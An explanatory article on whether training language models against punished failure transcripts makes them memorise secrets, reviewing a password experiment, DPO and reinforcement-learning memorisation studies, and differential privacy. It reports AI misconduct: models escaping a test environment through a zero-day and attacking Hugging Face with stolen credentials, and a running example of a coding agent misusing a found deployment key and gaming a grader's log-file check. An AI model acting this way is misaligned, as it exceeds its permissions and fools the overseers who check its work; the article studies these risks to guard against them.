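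Sometimes nobody knows that a transcript contains anything to remove. Claude Mythos Preview can find zero-days, which are flaws that the people responsible for the software don't know about, and often turn them into working exploits. An engineer reviewing a long transcript could easily mistake such an exploit for a known trick or a harmless quirk of the test environment, and would have no list of undiscovered flaws to check it against.

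A fix may also depend on another organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a zero-day in package-handling software, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI had told the software's vendor about the flaw but that a patch was still in progress. In one case a model had combined stolen credentials with zero-days to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. The owner could cancel the stolen credentials at once, but the flaw in the package-handling software would stay usable until people installed a patch.

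Cleaning one transcript perfectly may not be enough, because the same flaw can appear in many others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147 and had it try 250 times to build a working exploit. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. Mozilla had already fixed both. If it hadn't, a developer who wanted to train on those attempts would have had to find every description of the two bugs, each worded differently. A model that keeps finding a bug by itself doesn't need to have memorised it, and in that case patching the software protects people far more than cleaning the transcripts does.

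## Can a model learn a secret from text it is only punished for producing?

A model can learn a secret this way, but the only direct demonstration found a weak effect and used a training procedure designed to bring it out. Roger got a small language model to slightly favour passwords that it had seen only in text it was trained to avoid. How much this should worry a developer depends on whether training against real failures forces a model to memorise the secrets in them, as Roger's training did with the passwords. It mostly doesn't when the secret is a credential that the agent has just read in its environment, but the answer is less clear for a vulnerability.

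Negative knowledge can do harm only if punishment makes the model store the secret and something later brings it out in a different context. Roger suggests that ordinary training could bring it out. Punished transcripts may contain useful material, such as correct code that appears nowhere else in the training data. If a later stage rewards the model for writing correct code, it also rewards the model for using what it remembers of those transcripts, which could make the sensitive parts easier to recall too. In the running example, the failed episodes might contain the right names for the company's internal tools. Training the agent to use those names could then make it easier for the agent to recall the deployment key.

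This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a chatbot to write something its developers trained it to refuse. As Roger points out, jailbreaks usually recover things the model could do before that training. Negative knowledge would come from the punished text itself.

### Passwords the model met only as text to avoid

The experiment used Pythia-160M, an open language model with about 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each password was 16 tokens long, with every token drawn from the same set of 26. Each of the 2,560 "negative" passwords appeared 60 times in training.

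Every password followed a prefix, either "regular" or "reverse". After "regular", training always pushed the model away from the negative passwords. After "reverse", training eventually taught the model to write 95% of them, which Roger calls useful-negative passwords. Training never rewarded the model for writing the other 5%, a held-out set of 128 passwords.

Training had three phases:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 random passwords, after "regular", taught the model the format. It learned to give each of the 26 tokens about the same probability, which is the best anyone can do with random strings.
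2. DPO then trained the model on pairs of passwords, again after "regular". The chosen password in each pair was random and the rejected one was negative. The model learned to give all the negative passwords extremely low probabilities. During this phase Roger froze the second half of the network, so only the earlier layers could change.
3. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write the 2,432 useful passwords after "reverse". The DPO training and the training on random passwords continued alongside it, and the DPO loss had five times the weight of either fine-tuning task.

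In the third phase, the model could learn the 2,432 passwords one by one, in which case the held-out ones would stay at chance or below. Or it could learn that "reverse" means it should produce the strings it otherwise avoids, which would make the held-out passwords more likely too.

To tell these apart, Roger measured the average log-probability of the held-out passwords' tokens after "reverse":

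$$\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P_t\big(w_{n,l}\mid \text{reverse},\, w_{n,1},\ldots,w_{n,l-1}\big)$$

Here $w_{n,l}$ is token $l$ of password $n$, $N$ is the number of held-out passwords measured, $L$ is 16, and $t$ is a moment during the third phase. A model with no information about the passwords scores $\log(1/26)$, or about −3.26.

The result is the highest of many noisy measurements taken at different moments, which pushes the figure up even if the model has learned nothing. Roger therefore calculated the same maximum for random passwords, and it stayed slightly below −3.26. The choice of moment is very unlikely to explain the effect.

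### How much is 13% per token?

Over eight runs, each with a different set of passwords, the per-token probability of the held-out passwords averaged 13% above chance. The probability of the correct next token rose from 1 in 26 to about 1 in 23. Noise alone would produce an effect this strong fewer than three times in 10,000.

The gain compounds over the password's 16 characters. Since $1.13^{16}$ is about 7, the model was about seven times as likely as chance to write a typical held-out password in full. A random password of this kind contains $16 \times \log_2 26$, or about 75, bits of information. A factor of seven corresponds to 2.8 bits, so about 4% of the information in each secret leaked.

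An attacker could do almost nothing with that. At a billion guesses a second, sampling from the model would take around 200,000 years on average to hit a typical held-out password, compared with 1.4 million years for blind guessing. An attacker who obtained the finished model would probably do worse, because Roger could use the held-out passwords to find the best moment in training, and the curves show that the gain later subsides.

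An outsider could not easily carry out the third phase either, because it requires having most of the secrets in advance. The realistic danger is that a developer accidentally does something similar by training on useful parts of punished transcripts.

The experiment still shows that a model trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce a loss, can generate text it has met only with the lowest possible reward. Even a small effect is enough to show this if it is reliable. The 2.8 bits also measure only what came out after "reverse". By the end of the second phase, the model could distinguish 2,560 particular passwords from random strings, so its weights probably held considerably more information about them. Somebody with access to the model's probabilities might learn more by looking for strings to which it assigns abnormally low probability.

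### Prefixes, freezing and a toy circuit

The effect disappeared without the prefixes or when the whole network could change in the second phase. It appeared only in some of the Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the negative ones. The 25% limit makes sense if the model must be trained on many passwords that switch from forbidden to wanted before it treats them as a group.

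The paper is inconsistent about which half of the network was frozen. One sentence in the results gives the "first half", but the method description and a figure caption give the second. The second half is almost certainly correct, because it fits the reason for freezing. Later layers are closer to the model's output. If the last layer learned directly to lower the probability of each password's next token, the memory would be tied to that effect, and later training could hardly use it for anything else. Freezing the later layers forces the memory to form in earlier ones, where the rest of the network can still use it in other ways. Developers don't normally freeze half a network during safety training. The paper predicts that freezing will matter less in much larger models, but the experiment didn't test that.

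Roger illustrates the danger with a toy circuit. One part recognises a memorised password and retrieves the next token. Another outputs −1 if the prefix is "regular" and +1 if it is "reverse". The circuit multiplies the two results, so the retrieved token becomes less likely after "regular" and more likely after "reverse". All the passwords share this second part, so teaching the model to write the useful ones after "reverse" would make it write the held-out ones too.

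Some arithmetic shows how far the real model was from this. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. Suppose all 26 tokens have equal scores, until the memory changes the score of the correct one by $s$. The probability of the correct token is then

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 25}$$

With $s = -5$, an illustrative value, $p$ is 0.00027, or about 140 times below chance. If the switch worked perfectly, "reverse" would change $s$ to +5 and $p$ to 0.86, and the model would write the whole password about 8% of the time. The measured gain of 13% corresponds to an $s$ of only 0.13. The model must have learned the useful passwords mostly as individual strings, with a small effect on the rest. Asked by a reader about the mechanism, he said he wouldn't bet on anything as precise as the toy circuit, and guessed that the effect might be leakage between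 neighbouring directions in the model's activations.

### When does punishment require storing the secret?

The chosen and rejected passwords in the second phase were random strings from the same distribution. No general rule could separate them, so the model could reduce its loss only by remembering which strings were rejected.

Even so, the model could rank almost every pair correctly by remembering only the first five tokens of each password, less than a third of its length. There are about 11.9 million possible five-token beginnings, so a random password would share one with a negative password only about once in 4,600 cases. But DPO keeps updating the model after it ranks a pair correctly, so longer training might make it memorise the remaining tokens.

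The engineer's pair is different, because the agent reports the deployment key in one answer and uses it in the other. An agent can tell these answers apart with the rule "Don't use credentials you come across", without knowing this particular key, and the same rule would work for thousands of other pairs. If the agent has learned the rule from other episodes, it already ranks this pair correctly, so training on the pair changes its weights less.

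The way training updates the model also gives a reason to expect little memorisation of the key. When training lowers the log-probability of a token, the direct push on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. An agent that has started to type a key it has just read will copy each remaining character with near certainty, and if $p$ is 0.99, the push is 0.01. Most of the punishment for typing the key therefore falls on the point where the agent began to use it, which is what the engineer wants. In Roger's second phase, the model had no password to copy from, so $p$ began at 1/26 and the push at 0.96. The protection is incomplete because, if the engineer trains on the same episode repeatedly, $p$ falls and the push on the key's characters grows.

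The risk also depends on where the punished text comes from. In much reinforcement learning, the model trains only on outputs it has just produced, and no model produces a random 75-bit password by luck. If an agent types a working credential, it has either read it somewhere or already memorised it. Roger used DPO because reinforcement learning would have taken much longer to make the model memorise the passwords, and he expected long runs to give the same results. That seems optimistic for passwords that appear nowhere in the context, since the model would have to write one before it could be punished for it. Saved transcripts and the rejected responses in preference pairs can contain passwords the model has never produced.

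A real credential could sometimes be in much the same position as one of these passwords. A developer may shorten a long episode before training on it, keeping the command that contains the key but dropping the file where the agent found it. The model then has nothing to copy the key from. Repetition is also a risk. If one deployment key appears in hundreds of transcripts, always with the lowest reward, the model can avoid punishment just as well by recognising that key as by recognising credentials in general.

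The bug in the grader is more worrying than the key. Suppose the grader reports a pass whenever it finds a log file with a certain unusual name. The agent also creates log files in many episodes that deserve full marks. If the punished episode differs from those only in the file's name, the agent can't avoid the penalty by learning to behave better in general. It has to learn the name, which is the vulnerability. If the agent had also written in its reasoning that it was about to cheat the grader, it could learn to avoid cheating without learning the name. But a single low reward for a whole episode doesn't indicate which part was at fault, so training may discourage both the cheating and the use of that name.

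So whether a model memorises a secret depends on what distinguishes the punished text from the alternatives. A model is less likely to memorise most credentials, because their misuse is usually recognisable whatever characters they contain. Vulnerabilities vary more, and the model is most likely to need to memorise those that resemble normal work.

### How much information does a punishment carry?

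*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument that reinforcement learning needs to store little. According to the paper, the useful information in a sampled answer is its reward, which is at most one bit if the answer can only pass or fail, and the rest of the text is noise. Because the model writes new answers each time, the noise tends to cancel while the useful signal accumulates. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to mark what matters, so it has to treat every token of the example as equally informative.

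In one test, researchers trained only 13 numbers and kept the rest of the model fixed. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, too few to hold even three of the passwords in the experiment with Pythia. A model can evidently improve a lot through reinforcement learning without storing much text.

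But the argument applies less well to a failure transcript. The noise cancels only if it is unrelated to the reward, and a key that appears only in punished episodes always comes with a low reward. Reusing one saved transcript in training also loses the benefit of fresh answers. Morris and colleagues show how little a model needs to store to improve, but a model may store more than it needs when billions of weights are free to change.

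*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that a released model trained with reinforcement learning can show signs of which prompts its training used. The signs are clearest for prompts that were still changing the model, and less reliable for those it had already mastered. This fits the idea that an episode affects the model less once it has learned the same lesson from other episodes. However, evidence that a prompt was used in training does not show that someone could recover a password from it.

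There is also some evidence that models pick up the general lesson from few negative examples. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), researchers trained part of a system on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15% to its accuracy. The researchers think so few wrong answers can't have taught the model much new, and must have unlocked knowledge it already had. A model may well have some idea of what stealing a credential looks like before anyone punishes it for doing so, but it has no earlier knowledge of a random key.

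All of this assumes that training pushes the model away from the bad text, which labelling the text with a warning does not do. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code carrying labels such as "DO NOT USE". The model then produced the insecure patterns in 76.7% of its answers to new programming requests, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. Every answer from the model trained on warnings also reproduced the warning format. The rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably rests on about 30 answers. With so few answers, the small gap between the two kinds of training means little, but the large rise from 16.7% is much less likely to be chance.

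If the engineer wrote "never do this" above her transcript and fine-tuned the agent on it, she would still be teaching it the key. Roger makes a similar distinction about decision transformers, models that learn to generate sequences of actions to match a stated reward. Their training data includes bad sequences, each with a low reward stated at the start. It would not be surprising if material from these leaked into better sequences, because the model was trained to produce the bad ones too. Roger's own experiments never trained the model to produce the held-out passwords.

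### What later work adds

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on a larger model. The closest later test is by Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*. They invented 100 private identifiers and used DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer withheld the identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. The two answers in each pair differ in behaviour, as they would in the engineer's pairs, so a model could learn to withhold identifiers without storing any of them.

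Yang and colleagues gave each model the start of an identifier and measured the probability it assigned to the rest. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the average log-probability per token was −7.3 after training without the privacy pairs and between −11.8 and −31.9 with them. The smallest drop made each token about 80 times less likely on average. They interpret lower values as a weaker sign of memorisation, which is questionable for punished text. They didn't test unseen identifiers for comparison, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the model avoids only these 100 identifiers or avoids disclosing identifiers in general.

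Their membership inference test is more informative. It compared pairs used in training with similar pairs that were available but never used. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.47 and 0.54 for the privacy pairs, and between 0.66 and 0.81 for ordinary pairs about helpfulness on the same models. The test could therefore detect training on many ordinary pairs, but apparently not on the pairs containing secrets, as one would expect if the model had learned to withhold identifiers without storing them.

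The result is encouraging but weak. Each comparison used only 17 to 55 pairs of each kind, over three runs. Training lasted just 100 steps, so most identifiers probably came up a few times at most, compared with 60 times for the passwords. The comparisons could easily have missed an effect of 2.8 bits. Yang and colleagues also didn't try to recover the identifiers, either with extraction attacks or with anything like Roger's third phase.

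There is better evidence that retraining a model on some suppressed information can bring back the rest. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning methods, which aim to remove information from a trained model. They suppressed a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and checked whether the others returned. For facts from the model's original training, it regained at least 88% of its former accuracy on the others. They also tested random birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. These are closer to passwords because nobody can guess them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model regained less than 35% of its former accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining.

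Deeb and Roger then used the same method of freezing half the network on a model with about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers until the model was 98% accurate, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of these quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. This closely resembles the third phase of the password experiment, but the effect is far larger. However, they had taught the model the birthdays openly before suppressing them, so their result shows that memories can survive suppression and return, but is not evidence about whether punishment creates them.

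The same limit applies to the largest models tested. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used reinforcement learning to train models to answer obscure factual questions, none of which involved email addresses. Afterwards DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, could reproduce 37% of a sample of real addresses from Enron emails, up from 15.5%. As a control, much like the random passwords, they also asked for invented addresses, which the models never produced. The figures are again peaks, taken from the best point in training.

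The models had learned these addresses from ordinary text, long before the reinforcement learning. But the result removes one reassurance about the password experiment, which brought out the held-out secrets only by training on many others like them. Zhang and Mireshghallah needed no such training, so if punishment does store a secret, routine training on something harmless might be enough to make it easier to extract.

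Readers who discussed the password experiment with its author online raised another parallel. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements that carried one of two random tags, one for true statements and the other for false ones. In later training, the models absorbed new statements more readily if they had the tag for true ones. In both experiments, training on some items changed how a model treated others with the same marker. The password experiment's author agreed with the comparison and thought the earlier work had probably influenced his design. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed their effect at 1 billion parameters, and it grew with model size. A result from a 160-million-parameter model may therefore understate the danger. But this is only an analogy,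 and the password effect was absent from some of the Pythia models.

Another reader suggested that punishment might teach a model "these are the things to avoid saying", which later training could then bring back as a group. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* offers a similar interpretation, in which DPO introduces a "persona" that writes the passwords, and fine-tuning on some of them elicits this persona, so that it writes the others too. This describes the toy circuit well but exaggerates what happened in the real model, where fine-tuning recovered less than 5% of the information in each held-out password.

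A test closer to practice would combine these designs. It would need rejected answers that both show misbehaviour and contain a secret, with each secret repeated often enough that the model could plausibly memorise it, and a set of unseen secrets for comparison. Researchers would train the model against these answers, then train it to reveal some of the secrets in them and check whether the others became more likely than the unseen ones. The test should also include vulnerabilities that look like normal work, since a general lesson about behaviour is least likely to be enough for those.

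## How much do different training methods memorise?

Models seem to memorise much less of their training text under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning or direct preference methods such as DPO. But the best measurements cover text that developers wanted a model to produce. For text they wanted it to avoid, the strongest evidence is that an outsider can often tell which rejected answers were used in DPO training. This is much easier than recovering a secret from the training data.

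### The same programs under different training methods

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, put one set of programs through each stage of training a code-completion model. Such a model fills in the missing middle of a program, given the code before and after it. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and Google, used a "counterfactual" definition of memorisation. They split a training example into a prompt $x_p$ and a target $x_t$, and gave the prompt to two models: $f_1$, trained on the example, and a control model $f_2$, trained without it. The example counts as memorised if

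$$d\big(f_1(x_p),\, x_t\big) \le 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad d\big(f_2(x_p),\, x_t\big) > 0.1$$

Here $d$ is the number of single edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. The control is necessary because any competent model can predict some code, such as a closing bracket, without having trained on that line. Training a separate control for each example would have been impractical, so the researchers used one model that had trained on none of the test programs.

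They also dropped targets shorter than 10 tokens and targets that a model could copy because they closely resembled something in the prompt. This excludes the coding agent's situation, in which the agent reads the deployment key before typing it and so could repeat it without having memorised it.

The data consisted of 6,554 short Python programs that another model, Gemini Ultra, wrote for an invented cryptography library. Of these, 2,992 opened a file. The researchers replaced the file path in 1,489 of them with one of 100 made-up paths containing a person's name, and labelled those programs good. They left the paths in the other 1,503 unchanged and labelled those programs bad. They also gave a good label to every program that didn't open a file.

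| How the model was exposed to the data | Whole examples memorised | Made-up paths memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Direct preference learning (IPO) | 18.2 to 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Reward model trained on the data, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning only | Under 0.5% of prompts | Not measured separately |

In the reward-model case, the code model trained only on the scores that a smaller reward model gave its completions, never on the targets. Pappu and colleagues think it memorised so little because a score carries little information, which fits the argument by Morris and colleagues. The reward model did learn the data, since it gave clearly different scores to the good and bad paths, while a reward model trained on other code scored them about the same. A developer who uses this method therefore needs to keep the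 reward model's weights private as well as the code model's.

The gap between 17.6% and 0.9% probably overstates the difference somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned for 18 passes through the data, with a much higher learning rate than they used for the control model. The resulting model solved 6.7% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 18.3% for the control. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorisation.

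Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely. The researchers ran it on two Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, whereas the other figures come from Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion. The change of models could explain some of the difference in memorisation, but it is very unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

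The IPO result for paths is harder to interpret. Each program's path was drawn at random from the hundred, and only that path counted as correct. A model that had memorised all hundred paths but not which programs they belonged to would be right about 1% of the time by chance, so a score of 0.6% doesn't show that the models failed to learn the paths.

The 1,503 programs labelled bad are the most relevant to adversarial training, but Pappu and colleagues tested only those labelled good. They expected models to be more likely to memorise text that earns a higher reward. That is reasonable for reinforcement learning, which can only penalise text that the model itself writes. But their test can't settle the question for direct preference training, because it looks for text that the model readily produces. It would miss text that the model had memorised in full but been trained not to produce.

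### Training questions that came back word for word

The last row of the table matters for secrets that an agent reads but never types. Reinforcement learning does not directly make the text in an agent's context more or less likely, and the same is true of prompts. Pappu and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each prompt and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched the prompt's. Fewer than 0.5% of prompts matched after 70 passes through the data, and the rate stayed below 1% on the larger Gemini Pro.

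In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, however, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found training questions reproduced word for word in some of the 100,000 samples they collected from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning. For some questions, the probability the model gave to the text rose from $10^{-11}$ before reinforcement learning to $10^{-5}$ afterwards. The researchers found this surprising, because the training rewards correct answers rather than reciting questions, and they don't know the cause.

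This is compatible with the low rate that Google DeepMind found. The training set held 142,770 questions, so even if 700 were recovered in full, that would be less than 0.5%. Some of them may also have been in the original model's training data, although that wouldn't explain why they became more likely during reinforcement learning.

A millionfold increase in probability also matters much less for a random secret. A mathematics question with a probability of $10^{-11}$ is already fairly natural for the model to write, but the deployment key starts at one in $8 \times 10^{24}$, and the same increase would only raise it to one in $8 \times 10^{18}$.

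Barbero and colleagues also showed how much the measured rate depends on the test. They searched 100,000 texts generated by another open model, OLMo 2, for that model's fine-tuning data. When they required 90% similarity between strings, they found almost nothing. They then used an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings to similar lists of numbers. By their conservative estimate, string matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the data that could be extracted. In one case OLMo 2 had reproduced a multiple-choice question and its working, but with different wrong options. The string similarity was 0.70 and the embedding similarity was 0.99.

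String matching is a suitable test for memorisation of the deployment key, but not of the bug in the grader, because remembering the gist of the bug is enough. The Google DeepMind figures could therefore seriously understate how much a model retains about vulnerabilities. The embedding test could overstate memorisation because it had no control model, so it may count questions that OLMo 2 could have written just from knowing what such questions look like.

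Researchers can detect that a prompt was used in reinforcement learning even when the model doesn't recite it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* compares how often a model succeeds on each prompt before and after training, and how far its answers shift. This method scored 0.71 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that look for a memorised string scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the same models.

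For problems that a model failed every time, both before and after training, the score was only 0.53 to 0.69. Training barely penalised these failures, because the algorithms in these tests compare several attempts at the same problem, and when all of them fail, none is favoured over the others. The low score therefore doesn't show that failures in general are memorised less. A failure among successful attempts would be penalised much more, as the coding agent's would be if its other attempts at the job had worked.

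### What DPO reveals about rejected answers

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, did test punished text. They compared DPO with PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that they used with a reward model. Their membership inference test uses the same comparison as the DPO loss, namely how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. An unusually large rise suggests that it was a chosen answer in training, and an unusually large fall suggests that it was a rejected one. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on pairs of answers from the question site Stack Exchange, where users' votes had decided which was better. The test scored as follows:

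| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Rejected answers | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Whole pairs | 0.93 | 0.52 |

DPO made the model avoid the particular poor answers it had trained against more strongly than similar ones it hadn't, so its weights held information about those answers. This happened with ordinary data and an ordinary training procedure, whereas Roger froze half of a small network. But the person running the test already has the full answer and is only checking whether it was in the training data, while someone who doesn't know the deployment key would still have to find it.

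DPO led to much less detectable memorisation in a second task, where the model had to prefer positive film reviews. Mistral-7B scored 0.61 for rejected answers and 0.56 for whole pairs. It distinguished chosen from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of the first pass through the data. Feng and colleagues think it memorised little because it generalised so well on this easy task. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.77 for whole pairs on the same reviews.

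This supports the argument that punishing a model need not make it memorise a secret when a general rule separates good responses from bad ones. "Prefer the cheerful review" is such a rule, and so is "don't use credentials you come across". No such rule predicts which of two Stack Exchange programming answers will get more votes. The engineer's pair, in which the agent either reports the key or uses it, should therefore give results closer to those for the film reviews. A pair that differs only in an innocent-looking file name should give results closer to those for Stack Exchange.

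None of these experiments used the engineer's method, which punishes a saved episode by giving it a low reward. DPO's rejected answers are the nearest equivalent, because they too are fixed texts that training can punish repeatedly.

### Can a model remember something it was shown once?

A credential may appear in only one transcript. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that two models had been trained on once during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They excluded simple, repetitive passages, which they identified by how much a file compressor could shorten them. They then gave the models 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens the models generated into the original text.

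The vast majority of passages were not memorised, but those the model did memorise tended to persist. Some passages that seemed absent at one point in training could be reproduced thousands of steps later, without any further training on them. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation. They could also recover such passages earlier by adding a little random noise to the model's weights, trying 200 noisy versions and keeping the output that matched most closely. Prompting the unaltered model 200 times did not recover them. So a developer who checks only the finished model, by prompting it for the secret, could miss something that later training would expose.

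The passages may not have been unique. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated only if it shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with another. Two of their printed examples, an automated chat-room message and a blog's disclaimer about product claims, read like stock wording that would appear in many slightly different versions. A random key has no such near-copies. It is also hard to compress, and in the same experiments complex text was harder to memorise than simple text.

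The models learned these passages through ordinary next-token prediction, so the result is most relevant to an engineer who fine-tunes on a corrected episode that still contains the key. It doesn't show that punishing a model once would have the same effect.

### Using a reward model

Judging by the first table, training only a reward model on the sensitive text is the most effective of the cheap measures, and it need not make the finished model worse. In the Stack Exchange experiment, PPO left almost no detectable trace of the pairs and achieved a higher average reward than DPO. The main drawback is complexity, which many developers choose DPO to avoid.

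In the running example, the engineer would use the failure transcript to teach the reward model that stealing keys is bad, then train the agent on other repair jobs. The agent would encounter the old key only if one of those jobs contained it. But she would have to wait for the agent to misuse some credential during this training before the reward model could discourage it.

### The KL penalty also protects old memories

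A stronger KL penalty, which keeps a model closer to its starting point, reduces memorisation of reinforcement-learning prompts. The effect at Google DeepMind was tiny in absolute terms, with the memorisation rate below 0.5% even under the weakest penalty. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* reports that a stronger penalty hardly helped to hide which prompts a model had trained on. The one clear improvement came when the penalty was so strong that the model had almost stopped learning.

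If the starting model already contains a secret, the penalty helps to keep it there. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model until it produced the made-up paths in 54.8% of cases, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other code. The rate stayed at 54.8% with a strong penalty, but fell to 46.8% with a medium one and 12.6% with a weak one. With the weak penalty, the model's success at filling in single lines of code also fell, from 51% to 22%.

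The strength of the penalty mattered much less for whole programs. Of the 319 the model had memorised, between 43% and 47% stayed memorised at each of the three settings. The abstract says memorised examples survive "in the majority of cases", but these figures are slightly below half.

A weak KL penalty doesn't always make a model forget. Zhang and Mireshghallah used no penalty in their reinforcement learning, and it made old email addresses easier to extract. They rewarded the recall of facts, while Google DeepMind rewarded good code, which may explain the opposite results. Zhang and Mireshghallah didn't repeat the training with a penalty, so it isn't clear whether one would have prevented this.

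### Fewer repetitions

Duan and colleagues found that memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from one copy to ten has about as much effect as going from ten to a hundred. Removing duplicates takes little effort and has little downside for the developer, but the software has to look for repeated secrets as well as repeated documents, because two hundred different failure transcripts can all contain the same deployment key.

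More passes through the data also increase memorisation. Reusing one saved transcript 70 times exposes the model to the key 70 times, even if the dataset contains no duplicates. A higher learning rate has a similar effect. At Google DeepMind, raising it tenfold nearly doubled the memorisation of reinforcement-learning prompts over 14 passes.

### Adding privacy examples

Yang and colleagues propose mixing their privacy pairs into ordinary DPO training, which needs no change to the algorithm. They ran tests on the invented identifiers and also checked whether the added pairs made it harder to detect which of the other pairs a model had trained on.

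There is little sign that training with privacy pairs makes a model memorise less of its other training data, though it may teach the model discretion. The overall membership score fell from 0.80 without privacy pairs to about 0.6 with them, but this seems to be mainly because the test now included privacy pairs, which were hard to detect. With the largest amount of privacy pairs, the score for the helpfulness pairs alone was 0.81, almost the same as before, and the score for the harmlessness pairs was also 0.81.

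In the smaller of their two models, accuracy at preferring harmless answers also fell from 46% to 43% as the researchers added privacy pairs. Both figures are worse than chance, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a well-trained assistant.

### Differential privacy

All of these measures make memorisation less likely without ruling it out. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the result. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes $O$,

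$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an attacker trying to guess the deployment key, for example, can do only slightly better with a model trained on the record than with one trained without it.

Developers usually do this by limiting how much each record can affect an update and adding random noise. If the sensitive data is in human preferences, they can do it while training the reward model, and any model later trained against that reward model is covered too. That option isn't available when a program checks the answers, as the grader does in the running example, because there is no reward model.

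Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, therefore applied differential privacy to the reinforcement learning itself. They believe they are the first to do this with a privacy guarantee for this kind of training. For each problem, they combined the updates from all of the model's attempts, limited the size of the combined update, and added noise. Limiting each attempt's update separately would have given a weaker guarantee, because removing one problem from the data removes all the attempts at it.

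The noise was eight to nine times larger than the largest possible signal at each step, but the model still learned. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 85% and 90% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on a test of common-sense questions. Supervised fine-tuning with the same guarantee brought no detectable improvement in mathematics. These problems were short, so it is unknown how much of the improvement a coding agent would keep in episodes lasting hours.

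The main experiments used $\varepsilon = 8$ and a $\delta$ of about 1 in 70,000. Since $e^8$ is about 3,000, the guarantee is weak for some secrets. An attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, and the formula allows training to raise that to 30%. But for the 16-character deployment key, 3,000 times the chance of a blind guess is still negligible, so the limit is almost entirely $\delta$ and the attacker's chance is at most about 1 in 70,000. Zhao and colleagues also found that tightening $\varepsilon$ to 1 lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on one of the mathematics sets.

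Other results suggest that the best method depends on the model. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ways to stop fine-tuned Llama models from leaking people's names. Differential privacy worked best on the model with 1 billion parameters, while a round of DPO after fine-tuning was much more effective on a larger one. Neither stopped the leakage completely. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a private version of DPO for preference data. After ordinary DPO, an attacker was clearly better at guessing which of two answers people had preferred if the pair had been in the training data. This advantage was close to zero with the private version.

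The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues applies to each training problem separately, so it weakens if the deployment key is accessible in several repair jobs. Under the general rule for combining the limits, the attacker's maximum chance of success rises from 1 in 70,000 with one job to about 4% with two, and with three the formula gives no guarantee. A more careful calculation might give a tighter limit, but the engineer would still need to find out how many of her thousands of repair jobs contain the key.

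## Can training a model to avoid something reveal what it avoids?

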